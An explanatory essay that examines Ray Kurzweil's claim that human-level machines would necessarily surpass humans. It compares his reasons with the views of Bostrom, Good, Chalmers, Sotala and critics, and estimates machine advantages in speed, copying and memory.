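# Would human-level machines surpass humans by combining every human skill with the advantages of machines?

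## What did Kurzweil claim?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has written about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1980s. He led teams that built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, and he later joined Google. His two most famous predictions are that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that what he calls the Singularity, a period of technological change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, will come around 2045. Kurzweil argues that a machine that reaches the human level must go on to surpass it, because it would still have a computer's speed and memory. It could also pass what it learned to other machines almost at once, and it could combine the best human skills from every field, while a person has time to master only one or two.

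Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work people do about as well as they do it, and anyone who uses the term has to say whether they mean average people or experts. Peak skill is the level of the best human in one field. A system has coverage if it has peak skill in every field. Integration means using skills and knowledge from several fields together on one problem. Superhuman general performance means doing better than humans across nearly all intellectual work, and the standard is very different depending on whether "humans" means one person, an expert team or all of humanity.

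These terms are not Kurzweil's, and his idea of the human level is wider. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay he later expanded on in his books, Kurzweil (2001) counts musical and artistic talent, moving through the physical world and responding properly to emotion as parts of human intelligence that a machine would have to match.

### Six reasons

Kurzweil gave the full argument in the fifth chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "Robotics: Strong AI". He writes that AI at human levels "will necessarily greatly exceed human intelligence", then gives about six reasons, though he does not number them.

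Kurzweil begins with sharing knowledge, which he thinks machines can do much better than people. What a person has learned sits in the connections between brain cells and in the concentrations of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals from one cell to the next. People can't transfer that pattern directly, so they have to put what they know into words, from which the listener slowly builds a pattern of her own. Kurzweil grants that language set humans apart from other animals and helped make technology possible.

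Kurzweil also holds that most human skill consists of pattern recognition. Evolution tuned this ability to a narrow set of patterns, such as faces, objects and the sounds of speech. People are bad at finding patterns in financial data because evolution never selected for it. Once engineers fully master the methods of pattern recognition, he argues, a machine can apply them to any kind of data.

His third reason is that machines can pool their resources. Human teams manage things that no member could manage alone, but computers can combine processing power, memory and communications far more easily, and he expected the internet to become a worldwide grid that could form huge supercomputers on demand. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of the same book, takes this a good deal further: a million machines could join to become one and then separate again. (Humans call this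 falling in love, he adds, though we are not very good at it.)

Computers in 2005 could already store billions of facts without error, and Kurzweil said that this capacity was doubling every year. He claimed that as human knowledge moved onto the web, machines with such memory would be able to read, understand and combine all of it, whereas the last person who could grasp the whole of science lived hundreds of years ago. This compares machines with one person, not with humanity as a whole, which has already grasped everything it knows.

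The last reason matters most for combining skills. Kurzweil writes that machines can always perform at their peak and can combine peak skills. One person may have mastered composing music and another designing transistors, but the human brain has a fixed architecture, and nobody has the capacity or the time to reach the top in every specialised field. He also notes that "human level" is ambiguous, since in composing it could mean Beethoven's level or the average person's. He expects machines to match and then exceed the best humans in each area, which is a prediction of coverage in the terms above.

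It is harder to tell whether Kurzweil is also predicting integration. He speaks of machines that combine skills and synthesise knowledge, but he does not describe any problem that a composer who also designs transistors could solve and that a composer and a transistor designer working together could not. The example shows why one machine might beat any one person, but it gives much less reason to think that a machine would beat a well-chosen team.

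Kurzweil's reasons also differ in what they assume. A human-level machine would have copying, pooling and exact memory almost automatically, because ordinary computers already had them in 2005. Somebody would still have to build the abilities to read with understanding, recognise patterns in any data and reach peak skill in every field. The validity of the argument depends a good deal on how many of these abilities "human level" already includes. Kurzweil defines strong AI as AI that exceeds human intelligence, but soon afterwards argues that strong AI would imply superhuman AI, which his definition already makes true. In the second passage he evidently means a machine at the human level.

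None of the six reasons requires a machine to redesign itself. On Kurzweil's account, a machine whose design never changed after it reached the human level would still pull ahead of people by copying, remembering, reading and collecting skills. His argument therefore differs from a more famous one that the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, which Kurzweil quotes in *The Six Epochs*. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Kurzweil also believes in something like this, but as a later step.

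### French lessons and a speech recogniser

Kurzweil illustrates sharing with two examples, both of which appear in the 2001 essay.

Kurzweil's first point is that machines can share what they learn directly. If he learns French or reads *War and Peace*, he cannot download that knowledge into your head. You have to acquire it as painstakingly as he did. Brains lack what he calls "quick downloading ports", and he sees no reason why engineers would leave them out of a machine. When one computer picks up a skill or an insight, it can immediately share it with billions of others.

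The second comes from his own business. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil says he started a company in 1982 to build a voice-operated word processor. Personal computers were not fast enough to follow continuous speech until the late 1990s, when he dictated the rest of the book using the company's latest product. The 2001 essay describes how he and his colleagues spent years teaching a single research computer to recognize speech by playing it thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. A customer's computer does not need this training because it can download the trained patterns in seconds.

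This is a good real example, because the laborious part of learning happened once and the result was then easy to copy, which is not true of human skills. But according to another section of the same essay, each user still had to train the software. To show how fast software was getting cheaper and better, Kurzweil compares speech recognition software from 1985, 1995 and 2000. Over that period the price falls from $5,000 to $50, the vocabulary grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, and the training falls from 180 minutes to 60 and then to five. Five minutes is hardly a serious objection, but it shows that the download included only what the research computer had learned about speech in general, and each buyer had to supply a little more about their own voice.

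The two illustrations also differ in what the new skill is added to. The speech customer installs a complete trained system on a machine that had no such skill, while someone who downloaded French would be adding one skill to a mind already full of others, without disturbing them. Whether this difference matters depends on what the "trained patterns" in a modern AI system are.

### Weights, copies and agents

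Speech recognisers of the 1990s mostly used statistical models that were small by today's standards. Leading AI systems are now neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units, loosely inspired by brain cells and arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to units in the next layer. The weights determine the network's behaviour. They start out random, so an untrained network produces nonsense.

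Training is the process of adjusting them. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired answer and computes a number, the loss, which measures how wrong the output was. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every weight, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The program moves each weight a small step downhill:

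new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The learning rate is a number that developers choose to set the size of each step. Suppose a network has only one weight, equal to 0.5, and multiplies its input by it. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network outputs 1, and if the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 4. The slope is −8, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3. On the same input the network now outputs 2.6, and the loss falls to 0.16. Real training does this for billions of weights at once and repeats it over enormous numbers of examples. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns mainly by predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a program or a person can score the result.

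Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that contains everything the network has learned. No separate section of the list holds French. The ability to handle French depends on a great many weights, and many of them also contribute to English, arithmetic and the network's other skills. Copying the whole list is trivial, but extracting one skill and putting it into a different network is much harder.

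A model is the weights together with the design of the network, though people often use the word for a running copy too. To run a copy, a computer loads the weights into memory and starts processing a particular request. A company can run thousands of copies from the same weights at once, each with every skill that training produced, which is very much what Kurzweil had in mind when he wrote of sharing with billions of machines. In most present systems, though, running a copy does not change the weights. When a copy reads a long document or works out a clever solution, the result stays in its context, the text available to it during that session. Other copies can't use it unless someone saves the text and passes it on, or uses it in later training.

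An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, usually with tools. Software around the model lets it run a search, execute code or edit a file, then adds the result to the context and runs the model again to get the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent stops without finishing it. A system that opens a program, finds a bug, changes the code and reruns the tests is an agent, but a chatbot that answers a question about the bug is not. Kurzweil's machines of 2029 are clearly meant to do this kind of extended work.

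### One hundred people from a shopping mall

Kurzweil does not expect the machine to far surpass humanity on the day it arrives, even though his six reasons, read alone, suggest it would. He explains his view a page or so later in *The Singularity Is Near*, under the heading "Runaway AI".

Kurzweil accepts the logic of the argument that strong AI would lead to runaway improvement, but disputes that the first strong AI would set this off immediately. In that argument, one strong AI quickly becomes many, which have access to their own design and can understand and improve it. Each round produces a more capable AI in less time than the round before. Kurzweil objects to the timing because human intelligence has limits, as shown by the roughly six billion people alive when he was writing.

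Kurzweil argues that a hundred reasonably well-educated people from a shopping mall would not get very far if asked to improve human intelligence, even with the template of the human brain to work from. They would probably struggle to build a simple computer, and making them think faster and giving them more memory would not solve the problem right away. But a hundred scientists and engineers with the right training could improve a design that they had access to. A machine equivalent to a hundred such people, and later to a thousand and then a million, each working much faster than a biological human, would eventually bring about a rapid acceleration of intelligence.

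Kurzweil's test for human-level intelligence is the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. He says that passing it is comparable to matching an average educated human, and that computers will then need time to master all the necessary skills and to "marry these skills with all the necessary knowledge bases". He expects machines to pass the test around 2029. He predicts a period of consolidation after that, with rapid gains throughout, but does not expect the enormous expansion he calls the Singularity until the mid-2040s.

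The qualification matters because, by Kurzweil's own account, average people given more speed and memory would still need expertise to advance a science, at least to do so quickly. His case for acceleration therefore relies heavily on the last of the six reasons, the claim that machines will reach peak skill in each field. In the mall passage, he refers back to that claim as something he has already established. His verb "marry" is the closest he comes there to saying that using skills and knowledge together takes work beyond having them, but he does not say what that work consists of.

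### From 1999 to 2024

Kurzweil made the claim before 2005. He writes in *The Six Epochs* that his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, already presented a future in which machines greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the twenty-first century. In the prologue of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he writes that when a computer achieves a human level of intelligence, it will "necessarily roar past it". He kept reusing this sentence, with "soar" in place of "roar" from 2001 onward.

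That prologue gives a shorter list of reasons. Computers remember billions of facts where people struggle with a few phone numbers, they search databases in fractions of a second, they share what they know, and their circuits are at least a million times faster than neurons. Once machines can read, people can have them read all the world's literature. The prologue's list doesn't include the composer and the transistor designer. Kurzweil does predict that machines will overtake people at any particular skill, including our ability to place ideas in many different contexts, which is close to what integration requires. His evidence is chess, where Garry Kasparov was confident in 1990 that no computer would come near to beating him, programs kept gaining about forty-five rating points a year, and he lost in 1997. Kurzweil expects the same to happen in other fields, one after another. But a program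 that plays chess better than anyone alive may be able to do nothing else. A series of such victories by separate programs would produce peak skill in many fields without producing coverage, which requires one system to have all the skills. The 2005 chapter adds the combining of peak skills to the list of reasons, but only asserts that machines will do it.

Kurzweil's dates have changed little. In 1999 he expected computers to match the memory capacity and speed of the human brain by around 2020. In the 2001 essay he estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), written for *Scientific American*, repeats this total and predicts that a $1,000 computer will reach it around 2020 and that the software of intelligence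 will be largely mastered by 2029. In all of these texts he says that hardware is necessary but not sufficient. The 2008 article also retells the French example and again describes machines sharing what they learn with billions of others.

Kurzweil was less accurate about how the software would be built. In 2001 he called copying the design of the human brain the most compelling way to get it, and he expected increasingly detailed brain scans to supply the blueprint. He also mentioned training large neural networks to understand language and then letting them read everything. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he cites the large language models GPT-4 and Gemini as signs of progress, and these are much closer to the second method. The change of method makes little difference to the argument about human-level machines, since a trained network is at least as easy to copy as a simulated brain.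 It probably helps his case, because a network that learns from the writing of every profession starts with broader knowledge than a copy of one person's brain would have.

The 2024 book keeps the Singularity at around 2045 and describes it as a merger, in which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. In the introduction, Kurzweil calculates that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when *The Singularity Is Near* came out, and he concludes that the world is on schedule. The publisher's cover text credits him with predicting that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. It also says that AI will exceed human levels by the end of the decade, which leaves about a year between the two.

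## Does the conclusion follow from the premises?

Kurzweil gives a list of reasons rather than a chain of premises. To get from a machine that equals people to one that surpasses them, his argument needs four claims:

1. Machines will reach the human level.
2. When they do, they will keep the advantages of computers, such as speed, exact memory and easy copying.
3. One system can have coverage, meaning peak skill in every field.
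4. Coverage plus those advantages yields superhuman general performance.

The conclusion follows from the four premises if we add that developers actually achieve coverage, because a system has to be built, not just be possible, to surpass humans. Kurzweil wrote that human-level AI would "necessarily" exceed human intelligence, but that word suits a logical truth better than a forecast.

The claim that machines will reach the human level is a forecast about engineering. So is most of the claim that they will keep their advantages, but Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, treats this second claim as obvious. He writes that once people have complete models of human intelligence, machines will be able to combine human pattern recognition with "the natural advantages of machine intelligence". Any digital system can be copied with almost no effort, but it won't necessarily be fast. A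 machine could do human-level work and still need so much computation that it took a day to do what a person does in a minute. Exact memory isn't automatic either, because a neural network doesn't store what it has learned as a list of facts.

Coverage is also an empirical matter, and it does not follow from reaching the human level in the sense Kurzweil uses when he discusses the Turing test. A machine that matches an average educated adult does not match the best humans in any field. Defining the human level more strictly, as matching the best human in every field, would guarantee coverage, but the first claim would then have to establish it, which is easy to overlook.

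Suppose someone is 90 percent sure of the first claim, and 90 percent sure of each later claim given the ones before it. Her confidence in the conclusion should be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 percent, which makes it likely but far from certain. Unlike the others, the last of the four claims is nearly true by definition on one reading and quite uncertain on others, depending on which humans the machine has to surpass.

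### One person, a team and humanity

In this example, a chemist, a statistician and a physician are each at the top of their own field and mediocre in the other two. A machine equals the best of them in all three fields. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 100.

| | Chemistry | Statistics | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist | 95 | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| Statistician | 35 | 95 | 40 | 56.7 |
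| Physician | 30 | 45 | 95 | 56.7 |
| Machine | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The machine's average is about 40 points higher than that of any one of these people, and it beats each of them in two fields out of three. With a thousand fields, someone who had reached the top in two would tie the machine in those two and lose in the other 998. So coverage alone is enough for superhuman general performance when the comparison is with one person, without extra speed or copies. This version of the conclusion comes closest to justifying Kurzweil's "necessarily".

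Still, the machine doesn't beat the chemist at chemistry, which an average can obscure. A machine that scored 60 in every field would also have a higher average than any of the three specialists and beat each of them in two fields, but the chemist would be the better choice for a difficult chemistry problem.

The result changes when the three specialists work as a team. If the work divides by field, they can send each question to the right member and score 95 in every field, as the machine does. The team may even finish first. If there is one question in each field and each takes a week, the specialists can work in parallel and finish in a week, while a single copy of the machine working at human speed needs three. Three copies, or one copy running three times as fast, would match the team's time.

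Any gain over the team therefore has to come from something other than coverage. One possible source is speed, since a copy that works ten times as fast as a person gets through all three questions in about two days. Another is numbers, since a thousand copies can work on a thousand questions at once. A third is cost, since a machine that only matches the team's quality but costs a tenth as much will still win most of the business. None of these raises the quality of a single answer above 95, except on problems where more attempts or more time improve the answer.

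Integration could make the answers better. Suppose the chemist, the statistician and the physician have to plan a drug trial, and the plan is only as good as the weakest of the three skills. Working alone, the chemist would score 30, the statistician 35 and the physician 30, while the machine would score 95 using all its skills. The team would also score 95 if its members explained things to one another perfectly, so in this simple model the machine's advantage equals whatever the team loses through imperfect communication. If that loss were 20 points, the team would score 75.

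Kurzweil's point about the slowness of language gives some reason to expect a real loss. The model may also overestimate human teams, if some ideas occur only to a single mind that knows all three subjects. Or it may overestimate the machine. A system could score 95 on separate tests of chemistry, statistics and medicine and still fail to notice that a question about dosage is partly a question about statistics. The definition of coverage doesn't rule this out.

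Humanity is much harder to surpass than three specialists, because it already includes the best person at every skill and many others who are nearly as good. A single machine with coverage would match the best humans' quality but not exceed it, and would produce far less than humanity does. Coverage alone would not be enough to outperform humanity across nearly all intellectual work. Machines would also need either answers better than any human's, or enough copies to replace the output of millions of experts and some way of organising them.

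### Bostrom's three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished some of these possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and its designers can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, even if it is no faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares the gap between a quality superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and other animals.

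Most of Kurzweil's advantages fit the first two forms. Faster circuits give speed, while copying, sharing and pooling give a collective. Coverage fits none of the forms neatly. The machine in the table does only things that some human can do, so it lacks quality superintelligence. It would gain that only if integration let it solve problems no team could. Kurzweil's argument therefore gives much more support to the idea of machines that do more work than people, or do it sooner, than to that of machines that understand things people can't.

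Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example that a person working at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. A group also needs work that it can split up, and its members have to spend effort on communication. The summary tentatively concludes from this that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can. It then considers the objection that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast system could try varied approaches one after another. The reply is fair, but it assumes that the system already has the range of knowledge found in the group. A chemist who thought a hundred times faster would still need to use some of the extra time to study medicine before she could contribute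 what a doctor knows.

Bostrom also distinguishes direct reach, which is what a form of superintelligence can do as it stands, from indirect reach, which includes what it could do after creating the other forms. He thinks all three forms have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. But an argument that relies on machines creating better machines is different from the one Kurzweil makes with his six reasons.

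### Machines that improve machines

I. J. Good's 1965 argument depends on a single skill, designing machines. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers explains why each machine could improve on the last: people designed the first one, so if it can outdo any human design, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.

The machine in the table would not qualify as Good's ultraintelligent machine, because it only ties the best human in each field. Good starts by assuming the superiority that Kurzweil is trying to establish. But Good's mechanism requires far less than his definition, since a machine that was superb at designing AI could set it off even if it was hopeless at chemistry and medicine. Chalmers accepts that a system well below the human level overall might do so if it could improve itself, although he finds it unclear whether any such system exists. A machine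 with coverage would design AI only as well as the best human designer, so it would have to rely on speed and numbers to make faster progress than people were already making.

Chalmers divides the route to superintelligence into three steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something prevents it, such as a disaster or a deliberate decision.

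The step from AI to AI+ covers the same ground as Kurzweil's argument but rests on what Chalmers calls an extendible method. Such a method produces intelligent systems, and people can easily improve it so that it produces more intelligent ones. Having children is a method of creating human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain's internal processes, has the same problem. Past a certain point, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the brain it copies. Machine learning seems much more extendible, because developers can usually improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

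This matters for Kurzweil, who expected engineers to get the software of intelligence by studying the brain. If they had produced a faithful emulation that nobody knew how to improve, Chalmers's step would have stalled, at least for a time. Kurzweil's would not have, since people could still copy the emulation, run it on faster hardware and link it to others. Chalmers agrees that fast emulations or large clusters of them might speed up the path to AI+. But he stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, so a faster emulation would not itself be AI+. The two arguments therefore reach different conclusions, since Kurzweil's machines can outperform people without being cleverer than the cleverest person, which Chalmers's AI+ must be.

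From AI+ onwards, the machines do the improving. Chalmers identifies the assumption this stage mainly depends on, which he calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than its maker, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as capable as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, though he suspects that the gains would more likely grow. His evidence is that fairly small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while the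 average person designs nothing comparable.

Kurzweil's six reasons don't depend on the proportionality thesis, but Chalmers faces a coverage problem similar to Kurzweil's. He warns that a machine might keep improving at the ability it uses to improve itself, such as programming, without improving at other abilities people care about, such as solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and regards it as an open question, although he expects enough abilities to improve together to make the result interesting.

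### McDermott's critique

The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised Kurzweil in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006), published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Among other things, he argued against the idea that AI would bring about a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied in the same journal with *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007). Goertzel found McDermott's arguments against repeated self-improvement inadequate. He praised Kurzweil for working out one plausible scenario, in which human-level AI first arrives through brain emulation, but thought it could also come from systems quite unlike people that learn in virtual worlds.

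This dispute is mostly about what would happen after machines had surpassed people. Even if McDermott is entirely right about self-improvement, a machine with every human skill would still outperform any one person.

McDermott returned to the subject in a 2012 response to Chalmers, where he appealed to a conjecture in computer science, P ≠ NP. Roughly, the conjecture is that for some problems a computer can quickly check a proposed answer but has no method that always finds one quickly. Most computer scientists believe it. It seems a weak objection to superhuman machines, because people face the same limit, and a machine can be far better than people at such problems without solving all of them quickly.

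The conjecture does show why raw speed may help less than it appears to. In a scheduling problem where every extra job doubles the search time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more jobs in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. It would need a better method to get much further, and speed does not guarantee that it will find one.

### Lanier and the software problem

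Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, raised an earlier difficulty in his 2000 essay *One Half a Manifesto*. He argued that even if memory and processor speed were growing exponentially, the quality of software was not. He said programs remained unwieldy and brittle, and complained that people like Kurzweil expected the software of intelligence to appear but did not specify how.

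Kurzweil answered Lanier in *One Half of an Argument*. He pointed out that some complex software already worked very reliably, such as the programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. He also thought Lanier had forgotten how bad old programs were. He estimated that software developers' productivity doubled about every six years, and said that his teams of three or four people could do in a few months what, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people over a year.

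These figures roughly agree, since doubling every six years gives an 18-fold improvement in 25 years. But they give Lanier's objection considerable support. Kurzweil put the doubling time for the price-performance of processors at about one year. Between 2001 and 2030, the date he then gave for the software of human-level intelligence, his rates would make programmers about 28 times as productive and improve the price-performance of processors by a factor of over 500 million. If progress in AI had depended on people writing ever more code by hand, Lanier's objection would have been very strong.

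Kurzweil's better reply was that nobody would have to write it all by hand. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, but he estimated that the human genome contains only 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. The genome must therefore specify a fairly compact starting design, and most of the detail develops as the brain organises itself in response to the world. He proposed to learn that design by reverse engineering the brain, and cited Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he repeated this plan and added that programs had become more efficient at solving key algorithmic problems.

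Kurzweil accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties of one's current project. He wrote that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted the plan to finish it in fifteen years. The comparison is limited because sequencing the genome mainly meant speeding up something scientists could already do, whereas human-level AI required a method that nobody had. Even Chalmers, who was sympathetic to the larger idea, wrote in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

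Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later made a more precise version of the objection. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises his argument that human-level AI needs suitable software, which could be obtained in three ways: understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that a sufficiently detailed understanding of the brain was unlikely by 2045. He may well be right, but this matters less now that developers are taking the third route by training large networks on text. The success of these networks supports Kurzweil's point that complex abilities can come from systems that organise themselves.

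Lanier's objection is mainly about when machines will reach the human level, but it also raises one doubt about what would follow. Kurzweil assumes that a human-level machine will keep the strengths of computers, but it might also keep some of their weaknesses. Every copy made from the same weights would then have the same weaknesses. When a person misunderstands a problem, they usually have colleagues who don't, but a thousand identical copies may all get it wrong at once.

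## How large are the advantages of machines?

Kurzweil says much more about which advantages machines would have than about how large they are. We can estimate several of them from figures for present systems, and their sizes vary enormously. A language model writes perhaps thirty times as fast as a person talks, while a network link can be billions of times faster than speech at passing on what a machine has learned.

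### Sotala's four categories

Kaj Sotala, a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a more systematic list than Kurzweil's in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). He sorted the advantages of AI and uploads (emulations of particular people's brains) into four categories.

Hardware advantages are greater speed, more parallel processing and more memory. Self-improvement advantages come from a digital mind's access to its own code, which would let it replace its algorithms with better ones, design new mental modules for problems that brains handle badly, and remove boredom or fatigue. Better algorithms can matter more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a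 factor of about 43,000.

Co-operative advantages include copying, pursuing a common goal without conflict, communicating more clearly and transferring skills. The remaining category is human handicaps. For example, people often answer an easier question than the one they face, and they may hold beliefs because those beliefs are socially useful. A machine might lack these biases, although a model that learns from human writing could easily acquire some of them.

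Most of Kurzweil's six reasons fall under hardware and co-operation, but Sotala is clearer about the conditions under which the advantages would hold. Copying helps only if there is enough hardware to run the copies, and nearly all the advantages outside hardware and copying depend on how easy the mind is to modify. He says machines could share skills "to the extent that skills can be modularized", which seriously qualifies the claim for neural networks, because many weights contribute to each skill.

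Sotala also considers the objection that companies, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would only make them stronger. He replies that an organisation can do more work in parallel by hiring people, but hiring does not speed up steps that must happen one after another. Large organisations also become less efficient as they grow, and small interest groups can take them over.

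The philosopher John Danaher assessed Sotala's paper in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He counted three categories of advantages and set the human biases aside. He thought the advantages made "a reasonably powerful case" that AI would have a decisive advantage over people, but that they were "not quite enough in themselves" to support the larger conclusions people draw from them. For instance, someone who predicts an intelligence explosion must show that machines have the specific advantages that would cause one.

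Kurzweil's conclusion doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so two of Danaher's smaller doubts matter more here. Danaher points out that some of the operations involved in intelligence may not run in parallel. He also questions whether copies would co-operate perfectly, since some self-interest might be useful to an intelligent machine, and even ants in a colony don't co-operate perfectly.

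### Three million to one

In *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil estimates that signals travel at least three million times as fast in machines as in mammals' brains. Machines send signals at close to the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second, while the electrochemical signals in a mammal's brain travel at about 100 metres a second.

The arithmetic is right, but it compares how fast signals travel rather than how fast a system thinks. A signal needs a millisecond to cross ten centimetres of nerve and about a third of a nanosecond to cross the same distance in a machine. How long a task takes also depends on how many steps it needs and how much work the system can do at once. Kurzweil himself says that the brain's hundred trillion connections operate simultaneously, which is how people recognise subtle patterns so quickly.

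A large language model processes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. Generating one token takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. A model with a trillion weights therefore does about 2 trillion operations per token, or 200 trillion a second for a copy that generates 100 tokens a second. Kurzweil estimated that the brain does 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, which is 100 times as many.

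That comparison also deserves limited weight, because an operation in a chip and a signal between neurons are very different things. Sotala reports estimates of 10^11 to 10^14 operations a second for running an AI, and 10^18 to 10^25 for running a detailed emulation of a brain in real time. These estimates span fourteen orders of magnitude, so we can learn little about relative speed by dividing one by another.

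Computers also spend much of their time moving numbers instead of calculating with them. If memory delivers 10 trillion bytes a second, reading a trillion one-byte weights for each token takes a tenth of a second, which would limit a single copy of a model to about ten tokens a second. Operators get around this by spreading the weights over many chips and handling many requests each time the chips read them. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI* that moving data between memory and processors, or between chips, can become the main limit as models grow.

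A more useful comparison is how fast people and models handle words. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper about the brain's memory system for producing speech, puts the average speaking rate across languages at about six syllables a second, or about two three-syllable words. English words are usually shorter, so an English speaker says perhaps two or three a second. Adults read about four words a second silently. Commercial services typically run large models at about 50 to 200 tokens a second for each user, although specialised hardware can be much faster. Genewein and colleagues say current models can take in multiple books in seconds. The table's figure assumes this means three books of 100,000 words each in ten seconds.

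| | Person | Large language model | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing words | 2.5 a second, speaking | 75 a second (100 tokens) | 30 |
| Reading words | 4 a second | 30,000 a second | 7,500 |

A language model reads much faster than it writes because it can process many words of an existing text in parallel. It has to write one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it.

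These ratios do not measure thinking speed, because many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take more than eight minutes. A person might need a week to work out the same answer or might see it at once, so the machine's speed advantage depends on the task and can disappear when a person finds the answer obvious.

Adding hardware doesn't always help. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors complete it faster than one processor by a factor of

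1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If 95 percent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors finish it 19.6 times as fast as one, and no number of processors could finish it more than 20 times as fast. The extra processors may still be useful for solving a larger problem in the same time or for taking more factors into account.

Even so, small differences in speed add up. Sotala notes that a mind 10 percent faster than a person gains more than a month every year. A machine thirty times as fast as a person would do thirty years of human work in a year, if the work consisted only of producing text and never involved waiting for the outside world. This is far less than three million to one, but it would be a very large advantage in any job where it applied.

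### What a trillion weights can hold

A database can easily hold the billions of facts that Kurzweil had in mind, but a neural network has to fit both its facts and its skills into the same weights.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much data a model's weights can hold. They trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how many bits the trained model would save in compressing the data. As the amount of data increased, the saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the bits in a model's file therefore hold no memorised data. The largest models tested had 1.5 billion weights, so applying the result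 to a model with a trillion is a long extrapolation.

Other experiments give lower figures. Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits of knowledge per weight for made-up facts when the model saw each fact 1,000 times in training. Storing each weight in one byte did not reduce this capacity, but storing it in half a byte reduced it to 0.7 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per weight for random labels. The figure depends on what the network has to memorise and how researchers measure it.

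At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which *Physics of Language Models* estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. A model with a trillion weights could hold about 140 times as much. No person knows nearly this many facts.

Storing facts in a model's weights is inexact and takes many weights and much training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights, and a hundred passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database that already holds those facts exactly. A machine that needs exact memory can look facts up in a database, and a person with a computer can do the same more slowly.

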